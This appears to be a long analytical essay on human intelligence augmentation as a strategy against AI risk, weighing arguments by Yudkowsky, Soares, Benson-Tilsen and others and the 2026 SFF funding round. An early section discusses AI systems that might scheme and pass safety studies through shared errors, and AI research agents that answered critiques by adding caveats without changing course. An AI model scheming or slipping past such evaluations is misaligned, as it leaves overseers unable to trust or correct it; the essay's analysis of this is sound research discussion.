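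The agents had a mixed record of noticing when an idea does not work, the skill Yudkowsky and Soares most want from augmented people. The agents could get critical reviews from other AI systems, and none of the reviews they commissioned from a copy of the model recommended acceptance. Those reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and kept going in the same direction. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the data went against them, though they had more trouble thinking of something better.

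The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own solutions in mind. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. Even if AI systems are slow to acquire this sort of judgement, they have until about 2052, when the first people born through reprogenetics could start work, unless a halt stops AI from improving.

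OpenAI's figures on its own product are between these results. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

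OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028 and says it could also do alignment research. But it could equally work on making AI more powerful, and by mid-August OpenAI's agents were already working about three days for each day its human researchers worked. Carlsmith sees this as a reason to automate alignment research as quickly as possible, because human researchers could not keep up with automated capabilities research. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason to stop both. If Benson-Tilsen is right that extra brainpower helps alignment more than it helps AI development, that would apply to artificial brainpower too. The 2026 results offer little support for this, since the agents did best on work with clear scores, and Carlsmith thinks capabilities research has more of that work than alignment does.

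### Who checks the work

Carlsmith thinks humanity is good at judging research when there is a number to improve, and fairly good when researchers can test their ideas by experiment, as in physics or biology. He calls the rest conceptual research, which includes developing approaches that nobody can test yet, working out how AI might become dangerous, and writing the overall case that a system is safe. The only way to judge this research is to think and argue, and people who argue about philosophy or politics often never agree.

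He is hopeful that AI can do the experimental part first, and that a lot of that work would then produce better ways to judge the conceptual part. Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. He has pointed out that people in effective altruism spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, although both men were honest, and he expects them to do worse at judging AI systems that may be lying.

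Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that having each generation of AI help humans judge whether the next is safe could fail even if the AI systems are honest. Someone eventually has to combine all the research into an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Humans make systematic errors when judging such estimates, and nobody can safely test an estimate by releasing the system.

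Humans make errors in this work too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI to be harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. The models also make mistakes that a human would not think to look for. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things. They can also produce far more research than anyone has time to read.

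Shared errors can mislead people even when no single study is faulty. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. Each study would always clear a harmless system, and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so the chance that this system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption and would miss scheming every time. A scheming system would then pass all ten about 20% of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming would be about 17%. Someone who did not know about the assumption would be far too confident that the system was not scheming.

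Augmented humans might also share mistaken premises, since they would probably go to similar universities and read the same papers. But they would not be copies of one another, and nobody would have trained them on millions of examples of what reviewers like. Carlsmith also notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI.

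Augmented people might be most valuable as judges of alignment research done by AI systems, since they would be better able to follow it and would not share the systems' training. Their work would then complement the companies' plan. But the companies want to use AI researchers within a few years, before augmented people would be available, and Yudkowsky and Soares think unaugmented people can't judge the results.

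OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems, and that it can't assume its safety work will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company announced the research intern.

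## Critics who say smarter people would add to the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust automated alignment research partly because the same systems could build more powerful AI. Others in AI safety raise a similar objection to augmentation. They accept that smarter people might arrive in time to help with alignment, but worry that those people would also add to the danger.

Wei Dai has favoured augmentation since 2011, but he also wanted a written account of its dangers. In late 2025 he said that a pause and work on making AI systems better at philosophy would each reduce both the risk of AI taking over and the risk of people misusing the power that aligned AI would give them. When augmentation came up as a third candidate, he asked Benson-Tilsen whether he had a list of the potential risks of doing it, or even of attempting it. Benson-Tilsen pointed him to some Twitter posts, a short discussion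 of value drift, and an article he had written on the perils of engineering embryos, which aimed for breadth rather than depth.

In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen published a much fuller list of reasons, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He assumed that everyone would have access to augmentation, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be unworkable and wrong. He did not quantify the harms or how they compare with the benefits. He considers many of the reasons, as he states them, false or misleading, but he admits that some "do give me some real pause". Two months later, in *New cause area*, he was still not sure that augmentation reduces the risk from AI, though he thought it likely.

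### Faster AI research

Suppose that at today's pace AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If augmentation doubles the speed of both kinds of work, AGI arrives in 15 years and the solution in 30. The solution is still too late, and the disaster comes 15 years sooner. In general, if AGI is C years away, alignment is A years away, and augmentation speeds them up by factors c and a, alignment is ready first only if

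a ÷ c > A ÷ C

In this example, alignment research has to speed up more than twice as much as AI research. Benson-Tilsen makes the same argument without the numbers. He adds that people who want to build an aligned AI strong enough to protect the world from other AIs would probably need much of the same dangerous knowledge.

A halt has to cover the gap between the two dates, which is 30 years at today's pace but only 15 if both kinds of work go twice as fast. An equal speed-up is therefore useful if a halt really stops AI research, although it is harmful without one.

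Benson-Tilsen doubts that a halt could stop all AI research. He separates "Red" research, which runs ideas that already work at enormous scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find Red research by its chips, electricity and heat, but people can do Blue research on ordinary computers and in conversation. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off a runaway at any given time, but that Blue research brings AGI closer in the long run.

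Smarter people would speed up each kind of work according to how much of it consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share p of the work and smarter people do that part s times faster, the whole goes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose s is 5, and that thinking makes up 40% of Red research, which also has to wait for chips and money. Red research then goes about 1.5 times as fast. If thinking makes up 90% of alignment research, alignment goes about 3.6 times as fast, which is enough to win the race in the example. But thinking could easily make up 90% of Blue research too, and then both would speed up by the same factor. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

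This objection is a serious problem for Benson-Tilsen, who expects AGI to take decades because researchers lack important ideas. If he is right and AI development is not halted, augmented people will grow up while new ideas are still the main thing missing from AGI. If AGI is close instead, the children will be too young to do good or harm.

### Which work gains more

Benson-Tilsen expects smarter people to help alignment more than AI development, because alignment is harder and smarter people would be more cautious, but he also lists the strongest counterarguments. AI developers always have something to try, because they can see what current systems do badly and test whether a change helps. Alignment researchers mostly can't study the systems they worry about, because those systems don't exist yet. A new training method can be combined with many other designs, so one idea quickly leads to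 others, whereas a discovery in alignment is often that some approach won't work.

He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of arguments cannot settle it, so newcomers have to learn those results or waste their time. If alignment is similar, a thousand clever newcomers would help less than a few people who thought about it for a long time. He isn't sure that P versus NP developed this way.

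Alignment may also need patience, humility and the ability to stay sane while thinking about strange or frightening things, none of which a higher IQ guarantees. Under the formula, if only half of alignment research speeds up, the whole goes about 1.7 times as fast, which is slightly faster than Red research and much slower than Blue.

The size of the gain also matters, because Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment benefits mostly from extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from moderately able ones. If the average IQ of a million children rose by 15 points with the same spread, a normal curve would put about 22,750 of them above 145, up from 1,350, and about 32 above 175, up from less than one. The group above 175 would grow 110-fold and the group above 145 only 17-fold, so a modest gain favors AI development less than it first seems to. But it would still produce roughly 700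 people who could probably get a job at an AI company for each one who might do exceptional work on alignment, and nobody knows whether the normal curve holds that far out.

The danger would depend as much on what work smarter people chose as on their ability. Benson-Tilsen expects very clever people to like solitary, technical, ambitious puzzles, such as those in AI research. He suspects that some of them go into AI because they were bullied or had no friends of similar ability, and that a generation with plenty of such friends would rather do science together than build an AI to do it. He calls this speculative, and doesn't know whether such childhoods account for 4% or 40% of the smart children who go into AI. But he also points out that people have kept joining the largest AI projects despite years of warnings about extinction. Augmented children would hear the same warnings and be offered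 the same salaries.

David T, a reader of *New cause area*, doubted Benson-Tilsen's hope that augmentation would weaken the case for AGI, and thought people were building AGI because they believed they could and expected it to be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner than any genius. Benson-Tilsen wasn't confident either way. He replied that hopes of curing cancer would become the main public argument against a global ban, and that he wanted to remove that argument. That seems right, but it makes augmentation a way to help win a ban, and the promise of a cure from people not yet born might not persuade many patients.

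He has also become pessimistic about solving alignment at all. He told another reader that he was unsure whether the main benefit of augmentation was that some of the children might solve it or that they might find another way to make the world safe. If it is the second, alignment doesn't have to be solved before dangerous AI can be built, but somebody still has to stop that AI from being built.

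### Rules that can't keep up

Stopping AI research would depend on laws and social pressure, and Benson-Tilsen thinks augmentation would speed these up less than it would speed up research. Officials need time to understand a danger, argue about it and negotiate, and most officials and voters would have been born too early to benefit. He fears a threshold effect like the one in tax evasion or film piracy, where enforcement suddenly stops working once evaders get slightly better.

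The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would be vulnerable to this problem. If it lasts until augmented people are ready, the cleverest potential violators will be adults during its final years. Some of them could work as inspectors instead, but inspectors would have to find every serious project, because violators need only one to succeed.

Society might also find augmented people hard to persuade, understand or catch in a lie, because its methods for doing so come from experience with ordinary people. Benson-Tilsen adds that a bitter political fight over augmentation could distract governments from AI or make a treaty harder to reach. One answer he offers to his own reversal test is that humanity's present level of intelligence might be a good one because existing institutions have adapted to it, and a fast change in either direction would disrupt them.

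Some of the harm could come before any augmented child grows up. AI companies might speed up because they fear that augmented people would replace them or shut them down. A government might rush towards AGI because a rival was augmenting its citizens and refusing to share the method. These reactions matter even to people who expect AGI soon and can therefore dismiss the rest of the speed-up objection.

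### Cleverness without wisdom

Another worry is that augmentation might make people more capable without making them wiser, because biologists would select for IQ, which they can measure. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The change would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case it would do little direct harm.

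One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought this was the strongest argument against augmentation. The reader wanted a "WQ test" for wisdom, but said that none exists and that collecting enough data to select for wisdom would take far too long. Benson-Tilsen was interested in measuring wisdom, and thought that spreading better ideas, together with some added intelligence, could increase it.

Another commenter, assuming their own IQ was 145, estimated that about 11 million people were smarter than they were (six or seven million after a correction). Almost none of these people were trying to do anything about extinction from AI, the commenter said, naming the mathematician Terence Tao as one who was not. Ten years ago, one could say that these people had never thought about AI. Now, the commenter argued, it seems that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic competence, meaning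 the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. If so, augmentation would leave humanity's main weakness unchanged and might give people harder problems to deal with.

This is a good objection to the idea that smarter people will automatically see the danger. It is weaker evidence about competence, because many clever people have considered the arguments and disagree, or have other work they care about and nobody paying them to leave it. Benson-Tilsen's own list includes the point that society rarely rewards work whose benefits are distant and shared. But augmented people would face the same incentives, so it hardly matters to the plan which explanation is right. He told the commenter that he was still thinking it through, but guessed he would conclude that augmentation was very valuable, as were good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture.

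Dai worries that humans have safety problems of their own that are not only a matter of IQ. He sees no agreed method for working out what is right, and thinks humanity may need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. He also thinks that people take moral positions partly to compete for status, which few of them will admit. Greater intelligence might help produce the breakthrough, but it would certainly make people better at competing for status. Dai still favours augmentation, along with a pause that would also give people time to improve their reasoning and philosophy.

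### Values that drift

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* thought that augmentation repeats the alignment problem. In this view, the hard part of alignment is making a mind more intelligent without changing what it wants, and how to do this is no clearer for a human than for an AI.

Reprogenetics has one advantage here, because biologists would choose among variants that already exist in people, most of whom care about others. But variants that affect intelligence can affect personality too. Tyler Kolota, a reader of *New cause area*, feared that selecting for IQ would produce unhappy people who worked badly with others. Benson-Tilsen replied with figures from a 2018 genetic study by Jeanne Savage and colleagues, which found that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less depression (a genetic correlation of −0.27), less schizophrenia (−0.21) and less attention deficit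 disorder (−0.36), but more autism (0.25). This largely answers the objection for ordinary differences between people, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone carried hundreds of chosen variants at once. Also, none of the four conditions measures whether a person cares about strangers.

Upbringing might matter more than genes. David T doubted that children whose rich, driven parents had taught them from birth that they were superior would be immune to "alignment problems". Benson-Tilsen worries that the first parents to use a controversial technology will be unusually willing to break norms, overconfident, or keen to enlist their children in a cause. If other people persecuted the children, they might grow up with less reason to protect society. Governments that ignored a ban on augmentation might also ignore a ban on AGI.

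Riccardo Zucco, another reader, thought people should fear unaligned superintelligent humans as much as they fear unaligned AI, and perhaps more, because emotion, tribalism and bias drive human behaviour. He wanted funders to support moral enhancement, such as greater empathy and compassion, alongside cognitive enhancement. He suggested that a charity offering free cognitive enhancement could require recipients to accept moral enhancement too. Participation would be voluntary, and Zucco admitted that it was hard to say who should define moral improvement.

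The condition would apply only to people who needed the subsidy, so the wealthy parents David T had in mind could pay for intelligence alone, and their children would probably be the first enhanced. Moral enhancement would also mean choosing a child's personality, and Zucco himself warned later in the discussion that offering such choices early could turn the public against the whole technology. Benson-Tilsen thinks personality is harder to model genetically than intelligence. He would oppose any work on a genetic score for obedience, and a government's version of moral enhancement might closely resemble such a score.

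### Power in a few hands

Even well-meaning augmented people could be dangerous if there were few of them. Benson-Tilsen imagines a first generation who know each other, think alike and stop checking each other's mistakes. The public might trust them too much, and they might persuade people to let them build AGI. The plan to have augmented people solve alignment carries this risk because it relies on a small group whose reasoning most people can't follow and whose ability would make their mistakes convincing.

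*AI for human reasoning for rationalists*, a post about software that helps people think, describes how a group can use better foresight to gain money and influence, and then use these to extend its lead or mislead everyone else.

titotal, a commenter on *New cause area*, was more worried about whole populations. If Bulgarians adopted augmentation and Romanians banned it, titotal expected Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferiors, as groups who thought others genetically inferior have done throughout history. The inventors would have little say, because the public or a dictator would decide how to use the technology. Zucco feared that dictators would impose traits that made their countries more competitive and that democracies would feel forced to follow.

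Benson-Tilsen answered titotal that augmented children would vary so much, and overlap so much with others, that no clear group would form. This is plausible if millions of parents use the technology and each chooses differently, but much less plausible for the first few thousand children. He wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first and make it cheap and widely available. He pointed out that dictators could already force their subjects to use embryo selection and, as far as he knows, don't. He admitted that better technology would tempt them more, and suggested an international rule against forcing anyone to have children or to have certain personality traits.

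### Copied brains

Some supporters of augmentation reject brain emulation, or uploading, altogether. When MIRI's 2024 strategy update gave uploading as an example of what people should pursue, one reader objected that "data can't defend itself", a line from Sam Hughes's science fiction novel *Ra*. The reader argued that whoever owns the server has absolute power over an uploaded person. The owner could copy, alter or torture them, and could fit years of suffering into a minute by running them fast, before anyone noticed. The reader preferred biological augmentation and thought these points so obvious that MIRI's support for uploading was a reason to trust MIRI less.

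Another commenter thought uploaded people were more likely to endanger ordinary humans than the reverse. Uploads might think faster than everyone else, copy themselves instead of training successors, and edit their own brains, leaving ordinary humans unable to defend themselves. A third argued that after thousands of years of experience and many patches, an emulation would be a superintelligence with a tangled and poorly understood design, so engineers might as well build something simpler that they could check. Someone replied that many people would identify with an emulation in a way they never would with an AI, and that an emulation that behaved like a human was aligned by definition. That definition is too generous, because many humans with much less power have behaved terribly.

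Benson-Tilsen has a more technical reason to expect an emulation's values to go wrong. In his *Overview* he writes that the structures beneath the brain's cortex are especially important to what people value, and that they vary more in their biology than the cortex does. Copying them accurately would take much more work. A team in a hurry might therefore reproduce a person's reasoning before their values, or never reproduce the values at all. He would not recommend a grant for an emulation project unless someone changed his mind about its safety.

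The reader who quoted Hughes granted that encryption could in theory stop a server's owner from reading or altering an uploaded person. But the reader pointed out that encryption would slow the emulation, and that companies would save money by running people unprotected in large data centres that they claimed were secure. The reader expected uploaded people to be about as safe as credit card numbers are now.

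## Those who call it a hedge worth some money

Some people expect human augmentation to come too late and worry about its dangers, but would still put some money into it. If AI progresses slowly or governments halt it, smarter researchers could arrive in time to be very useful. Because almost nobody is working on augmentation, a modest sum might achieve a lot. This view doesn't require believing that today's researchers are bound to fail.

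Riccardo Zucco, who wanted donors to support moral enhancement, stated this view most plainly in the comments on *New cause area*. He called augmentation a "secondary strategy" that might deserve part of the money as a hedge. He thought making it a top cause would mean committing fully to something that divides even effective altruists. Benson-Tilsen largely conceded the point, agreeing that augmentation should not immediately become a top priority. He said he was asking for some people to investigate whether it deserved substantially more investment.

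Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly as cautious when they ask for money. On the If Anyone Builds It page, they are more confident that augmentation is "a highly leveraged option" that needs more investment than they are that it will work. They consider it the most promising way forward without AI that they currently know of. Elsewhere on the site, they invite funders, biologists and policymakers to get in touch, and they offer introductions because they are not experts in the biotechnology themselves.

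Some supporters of this view work on other things, or expect AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does. Carlsmith favours cautious work on enhancement, though he is more interested in automating alignment research. The person who featured Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on LessWrong had shorter timelines than he did, at least without a successful pause, but thought his argument was basically correct and wanted more people working on augmentation now. Another reader expected the world to face existential risks for more than 20 years, and so thought a bet on augmentation was clearly useful, but wondered whether improving how groups think together would be better. None of them said how much money they had in mind.

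### Working for the slower worlds

Benson-Tilsen argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people should work on projects that would help if AGI is 20 or 50 years away, as well as on projects for the next ten years. He thinks everyone will die if AGI comes in five years, because nobody will have solved alignment by then. He therefore thinks people who can't do anything about that case should work on something that would help later.

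He also thinks the shortage of slow projects sustains itself. People don't propose them because they expect no funding, and funders don't feel they are missing anything because they see no good proposals.

Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Nick Bostrom, makes a similar argument about slow projects in general. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early AGI has advantages, because it is more concrete and society would be least prepared for it. But he disagreed with advising everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two, and wanted people to specialise in different parts of a balanced portfolio. His recommendations in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* include a moratorium on superintelligence and a mix of work that would make sense whether AGI came next year or after 2040.

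This supports slow projects in general, so augmentation would have to compete with other slow projects. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *Views* listed several, including better methods of collective decision-making and social networks that polarise people less. Such projects might help a little within a few years, but if alignment is too hard for anyone alive, they would probably do less to solve it than augmentation would.

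Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests comparing projects aimed at different dates by multiplying the probability of each timeline by the project's leverage, meaning the good it would do if that timeline came true. The formula for speeding up augmentation already has this structure, with r as the leverage, but r may differ by date. If AGI comes only in the 2060s, ordinary researchers will have had about 40 more years to work on alignment, probably with much more money. They may have left less for augmented people to do, which would make r smaller than if AGI came earlier.

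Yudkowsky would answer that ordinary researchers will still be stuck. The hedge is therefore worth most to people who share his pessimism about alignment but don't share the common belief that AGI is close. Someone who thinks he gave up on today's researchers too soon should use a lower r.

### The third person or the three-thousandth

"Hedge" is a slightly misleading word here. Investors dislike large swings, so they may buy a hedge with a poor average return because it pays when the rest of the portfolio fails. A donor who only wants to lower the chance of extinction has no such reason to accept a poor average return. That donor should put each dollar wherever it lowers the chance most, and has a reason to split the money only if each extra dollar does less as a project grows.

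Benson-Tilsen's argument from neglect fits this view better. He asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the third working on accelerating augmentation. Suppose the value of an extra worker is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. With 3,000 people in AI safety and three in augmentation, one more person would do as much good in augmentation as in AI safety even if augmentation mattered only a thousandth as much.

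That rule is too generous if three people can't do much without laboratories, and biology needs a lot of laboratory work. The count of three also covers only people who are deliberately speeding up augmentation, while many more geneticists and stem-cell biologists work on the same methods for other reasons. But the argument would still hold if the true ratio were fifty rather than a thousand. The field also may not stay so small, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund now has a grant round for augmentation.

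### A break-even price

For the forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2050, getting augmented researchers ten years sooner lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.65 percentage points. That is about 0.065 points, or one chance in 1,500, for each year saved.

Suppose bringing augmentation forward by one year costs $100 million, though nobody has a reliable estimate. Augmentation is then the better buy only if spending the same amount on alignment research would lower the risk by less than 0.065 points.

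The table gives this break-even figure for three forecasts and three prices. Each number is how many percentage points $100 million of alignment research would have to cut the risk by to match augmentation. The middle row is for someone whose median date for AGI is 2030 but who sees a 10% chance of a halt lasting until 2046.

| Forecast | A year costs $20 million | A year costs $100 million | A year costs $1 billion |
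|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2050, no halt | 0.32 | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| Median of 2030, 10% chance of a halt until 2046 | 0.047 | 0.0093 | 0.0009 |
| Median of 2030, no halt | 0.011 | 0.0023 | 0.0002 |

Nobody has measured how much $100 million of alignment research lowers the risk either. The LessWrong writer who compared the field with CERN guessed that twenty years of technical and governance work had cost less than about €1.2 billion. If all that work lowered the risk by one percentage point, that is at least 0.08 points for every €100 million, close to the 0.065 in the table. Augmentation in the top row looks much better if the work lowered the risk by a tenth of a point, and much worse if it lowered it by five. The next €100 million would probably lower the risk by less than the average €100 million has so far.

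Zucco asked Benson-Tilsen whether an extra dollar would do more good in augmentation than in alignment, and whether he would even move a dollar from alignment to augmentation. Benson-Tilsen answered that extra money is much better spent on a global ban, augmentation or both than on more alignment research. After about a decade working on alignment, he had concluded that adding resources basically doesn't help at the moment. He admitted that this view was controversial, but suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would agree.

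If he is right about alignment research, augmentation is the better choice in every cell of the table, and he does not need the argument about hedging. The table is more useful to people who think alignment research does some good. They might still prefer augmentation if they expect AGI to take decades. But if their median estimate for AGI is 2030, they would have to think that spending on alignment achieves very little, or that speeding up augmentation by a year costs very little.

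One LessWrong commenter thought that people make too much of timelines. Replying to someone who saw a two-thirds chance that AGI would make augmentation irrelevant, the commenter said this only divided the expected value by three, while projects can differ by much more in their cost and chance of success. The arithmetic is right, but the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 28, so someone with very short timelines can't treat timelines as a minor factor.

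Counting only dollars also leaves out the harm to a funder's reputation. Another reader of *New cause area* thought that reopening the topic of eugenics damaged effective altruists' work in poorer countries and drove away people who might have joined the movement. Benson-Tilsen rejects eugenics and thinks a good version of reprogenetics would be opposed to it, but he conceded that explaining this to newcomers would take significant work. Zucco thought a marginal investment would be easier to defend than a top cause. But a small grant might offend people nearly as much as a large one, which counts against a modest hedge in particular.

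### Whether the money would speed anything up

The break-even calculation assumes that a donor can buy a year. Benson-Tilsen expected someone to object that all the good science already has funding and that he knows nothing about it. He was sympathetic, since he is not a trained biologist and thinks most augmentation methods are unpromising, but he still believes parts of reprogenetics could use much more money. He offered to pay an expert chosen by a critic to examine his arguments. He has had some of those arguments checked piecemeal but isn't fully satisfied with the checks.

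His claim in the *Overview* that very large sums would greatly accelerate the technology is also hard to test. He opens that essay with a table of what he repeatedly calls made-up numbers. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* he admits that people may find it implausible to speed up such a plan by five or ten years. David T, the reader who doubted that augmentation would weaken the case for AGI, thought the research was complex, expensive and slow. He was not sure it had individual projects an outside donor could usefully fund.

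Benson-Tilsen's reasons for preferring reprogenetics make this problem worse. He writes in the FAQ that statistical genetics, reproductive science and stem-cell biology are each advancing on their own, and that parents and companies have strong incentives to develop the technology. If so, other people will pay for much of the work anyway. If $100 million brought the first augmented researchers forward by only three months, the gain for the forecaster in the top row would fall from 0.065 to 0.016 points.

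Early money would do the most where companies don't yet see a profit. Companies can already sell embryo screening, but the methods needed for very large gains are further from the market because biologists still have to solve the epigenetic problem with laboratory-grown cells. A donor could pay for that work and leave screening to the companies. This is a plausible case for a modest sum, although money could only make a method ready sooner, and the children would still need the same number of years to grow up.

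### A hedge that may need the halt

Benson-Tilsen's calculation in *The benefit of intervening sooner* assumes that the arrival of catastrophic AI and the progress of the plan are independent, which he says may not be realistic. The assumption is reasonable for someone who expects AGI to take decades. That person can fund augmentation without caring much whether governments agree to halt AI development.

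Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat the proposal as a hedge, because they don't expect augmented researchers to win an arms race. Benson-Tilsen also relied on delaying AGI, which he called the only hope when he asked for donations in Manifund's *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*.

They see augmentation as protection in case a halt succeeds but ordinary researchers stay stuck on alignment, so that governments eventually have to choose between extending the halt indefinitely and taking the risk of ending it. People campaigning for a halt have reason to prepare for that, since it is a real possibility. If governments never agree to a halt and AGI comes soon, augmentation gives no protection, and the money is lost along with everything else.

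In the middle row of the table, nearly four-fifths of the value of speeding up augmentation comes from the 10% chance of a halt. If that chance rose to 20%, a year of speed-up would be worth about 1.8 times as much. A donor with short timelines might therefore do better to fund work toward a halt first. But the children need decades to grow up, and a donor who waited for governments to sign a treaty would lose some of the time the treaty was meant to provide.

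### Whether healthier children count

Reprogenetics could also prevent disease, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be worth pursuing even if AI posed no danger. When the Berkeley Genomics Project asks for donations, it puts lower disease risk first and the danger from AI second. Benson-Tilsen describes the approach as "reprogenetics for its own sake, for the sake of X-risk reduction". He wants to be open about his own motive while pursuing aims that people who don't share it would also support.

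The medical benefits would begin at birth, about twenty years before the children could do alignment research, and would be real even if augmented people never solved alignment. David T thought treating debilitating genetic conditions was the more obviously positive use of the technology. Benson-Tilsen estimates that strong reprogenetics would save at least hundreds of thousands of lives if people adopted it widely.

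A donor who counts these lives should compare reprogenetics with other ways of improving health, such as removing lead, as well as with alignment research. The medical market also weakens the argument that the field is neglected, because the more parents will pay for healthier children, the less charitable funding the technology needs.

He also says weaker reprogenetics could deliver much of the health benefit but not much of the gain in intelligence. Someone who cares mainly about disease could therefore stop at better embryo screening. The main reason to pay for going further, to children far more able than today's best scientists, would have to be what those children might do about AI.

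## What AI-risk funders have paid for

Few funders who act on AI risk have paid for augmentation so far. The largest commitment comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits outside panels to recommend grants. In 2026 SFF opened a grant round for human self-enhancement with a budget of $2 million to $4 million.

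### The 2026 round for human self-enhancement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Most of it, $14 million to $28 million, was for the Main Round, where AI organisations usually apply. The rest was to be split equally among three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" (HSEE). Each theme round has its own panel, and Tallinn funds all three.

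SFF begins its call for applications by noting that people have long used clothing, wheels, antibiotics, paper and eyeglasses to improve their bodies and minds. It then warns that AI could replace the human species entirely, and quotes the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. It argues that enhancement, "especially intelligence enhancement", would give humans an alternative way to keep pace with AI economically and ecologically. The round pays for technical research on enhancement and for philosophical research on how people should use it.

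Alignment research and a halt to AI development are central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but SFF's reasons for the round include neither. SFF hopes that people can remain competitive with AI. Reprogenetics alone seems unlikely to achieve this, because children take so long to grow up. The argument makes more sense if AI progress slows or if someone finds a method that works on adults.

In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Liron Shapira, who sits on the panel for the Main Round's general track, summarised Tallinn's priorities for possible applicants. Shapira says Tallinn's first priority is reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Tallinn separates "restrictive" work, such as speed limits on training runs and global off switches, from "constructive" work, which accepts that AI may come anyway and tries to make it go well. The constructive list includes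 "collective intelligence enhancement", which may mean helping groups think better together rather than changing anyone's brain. But if Tallinn also sees the HSEE round as constructive work, he is paying for augmentation in case the restrictions fail, whereas MIRI wants it to follow a successful halt.

The budget also suggests that SFF is experimenting with augmentation rather than convinced of it. SFF gave augmentation the same amount as climate change and animal welfare, and it describes all three themes as areas that may not have found support in its earlier rounds.

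According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed more than the top of its estimate in every round from the second half of 2022 to 2025. A 2024 round devoted to building safety guarantees into AI hardware, for example, came to $4.1 million against an estimate of $1 million to $4 million. But in 2025 the three-person panel for SFF's Fairness Track recommended only $1.8 million, below its range of $2 million to $4 million.

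### How the panel divides the money

An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant first. Any one of the "speculators", a group of trusted people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve this early payment without waiting for the panel. More than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had received one. Speculators can also move an application into a theme round if they think it has a better chance there. Most organisations get the money within a month of approval, so some HSEE applicants have probably been spending theirs since the summer.

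Charities and companies can both apply, and SFF can either invest in a company or give it a grant. This matters for augmentation because companies do much of the work on embryos. Researchers without an employer need a charity to receive the money for them.

The panel then uses a method that SFF calls the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at each level of funding. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct the next dollar. Software uses these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers, and in 2025 Tallinn could make some final adjustments.

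This method can fund a project that would lose a majority vote. Suppose three recommenders each direct $1 million, and a gene-editing company asks for $600,000. One recommender thinks it is the best applicant by far, and the other two would give it nothing. The company could still get the full $600,000 from the first recommender's share. SFF says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

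This helps augmentation, which a cautious committee might reject only because it is controversial. It also means the choice of recommenders largely determines what the round funds.

### What Benson-Tilsen said he would back

Benson-Tilsen is one of several recommenders for the HSEE round. He has pointed out that he doesn't have the final say over grants, and his guide for applicants gives only his own views. But because one enthusiastic recommender can have so much influence, his preferences are a reasonable clue to where part of the money will go.

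He mainly wants large gains here too, although he might support a project with a decent chance of a small but real increase. His ideal applicant would explain how a method could work, set out the steps to a finished technology, analyse the main obstacles and propose a project to remove some of them. He admits this is unrealistic and that a good project might do only one or two of these things. He expected to set a high bar and thought he would be fairly unlikely to recommend anyone he had not spoken to.

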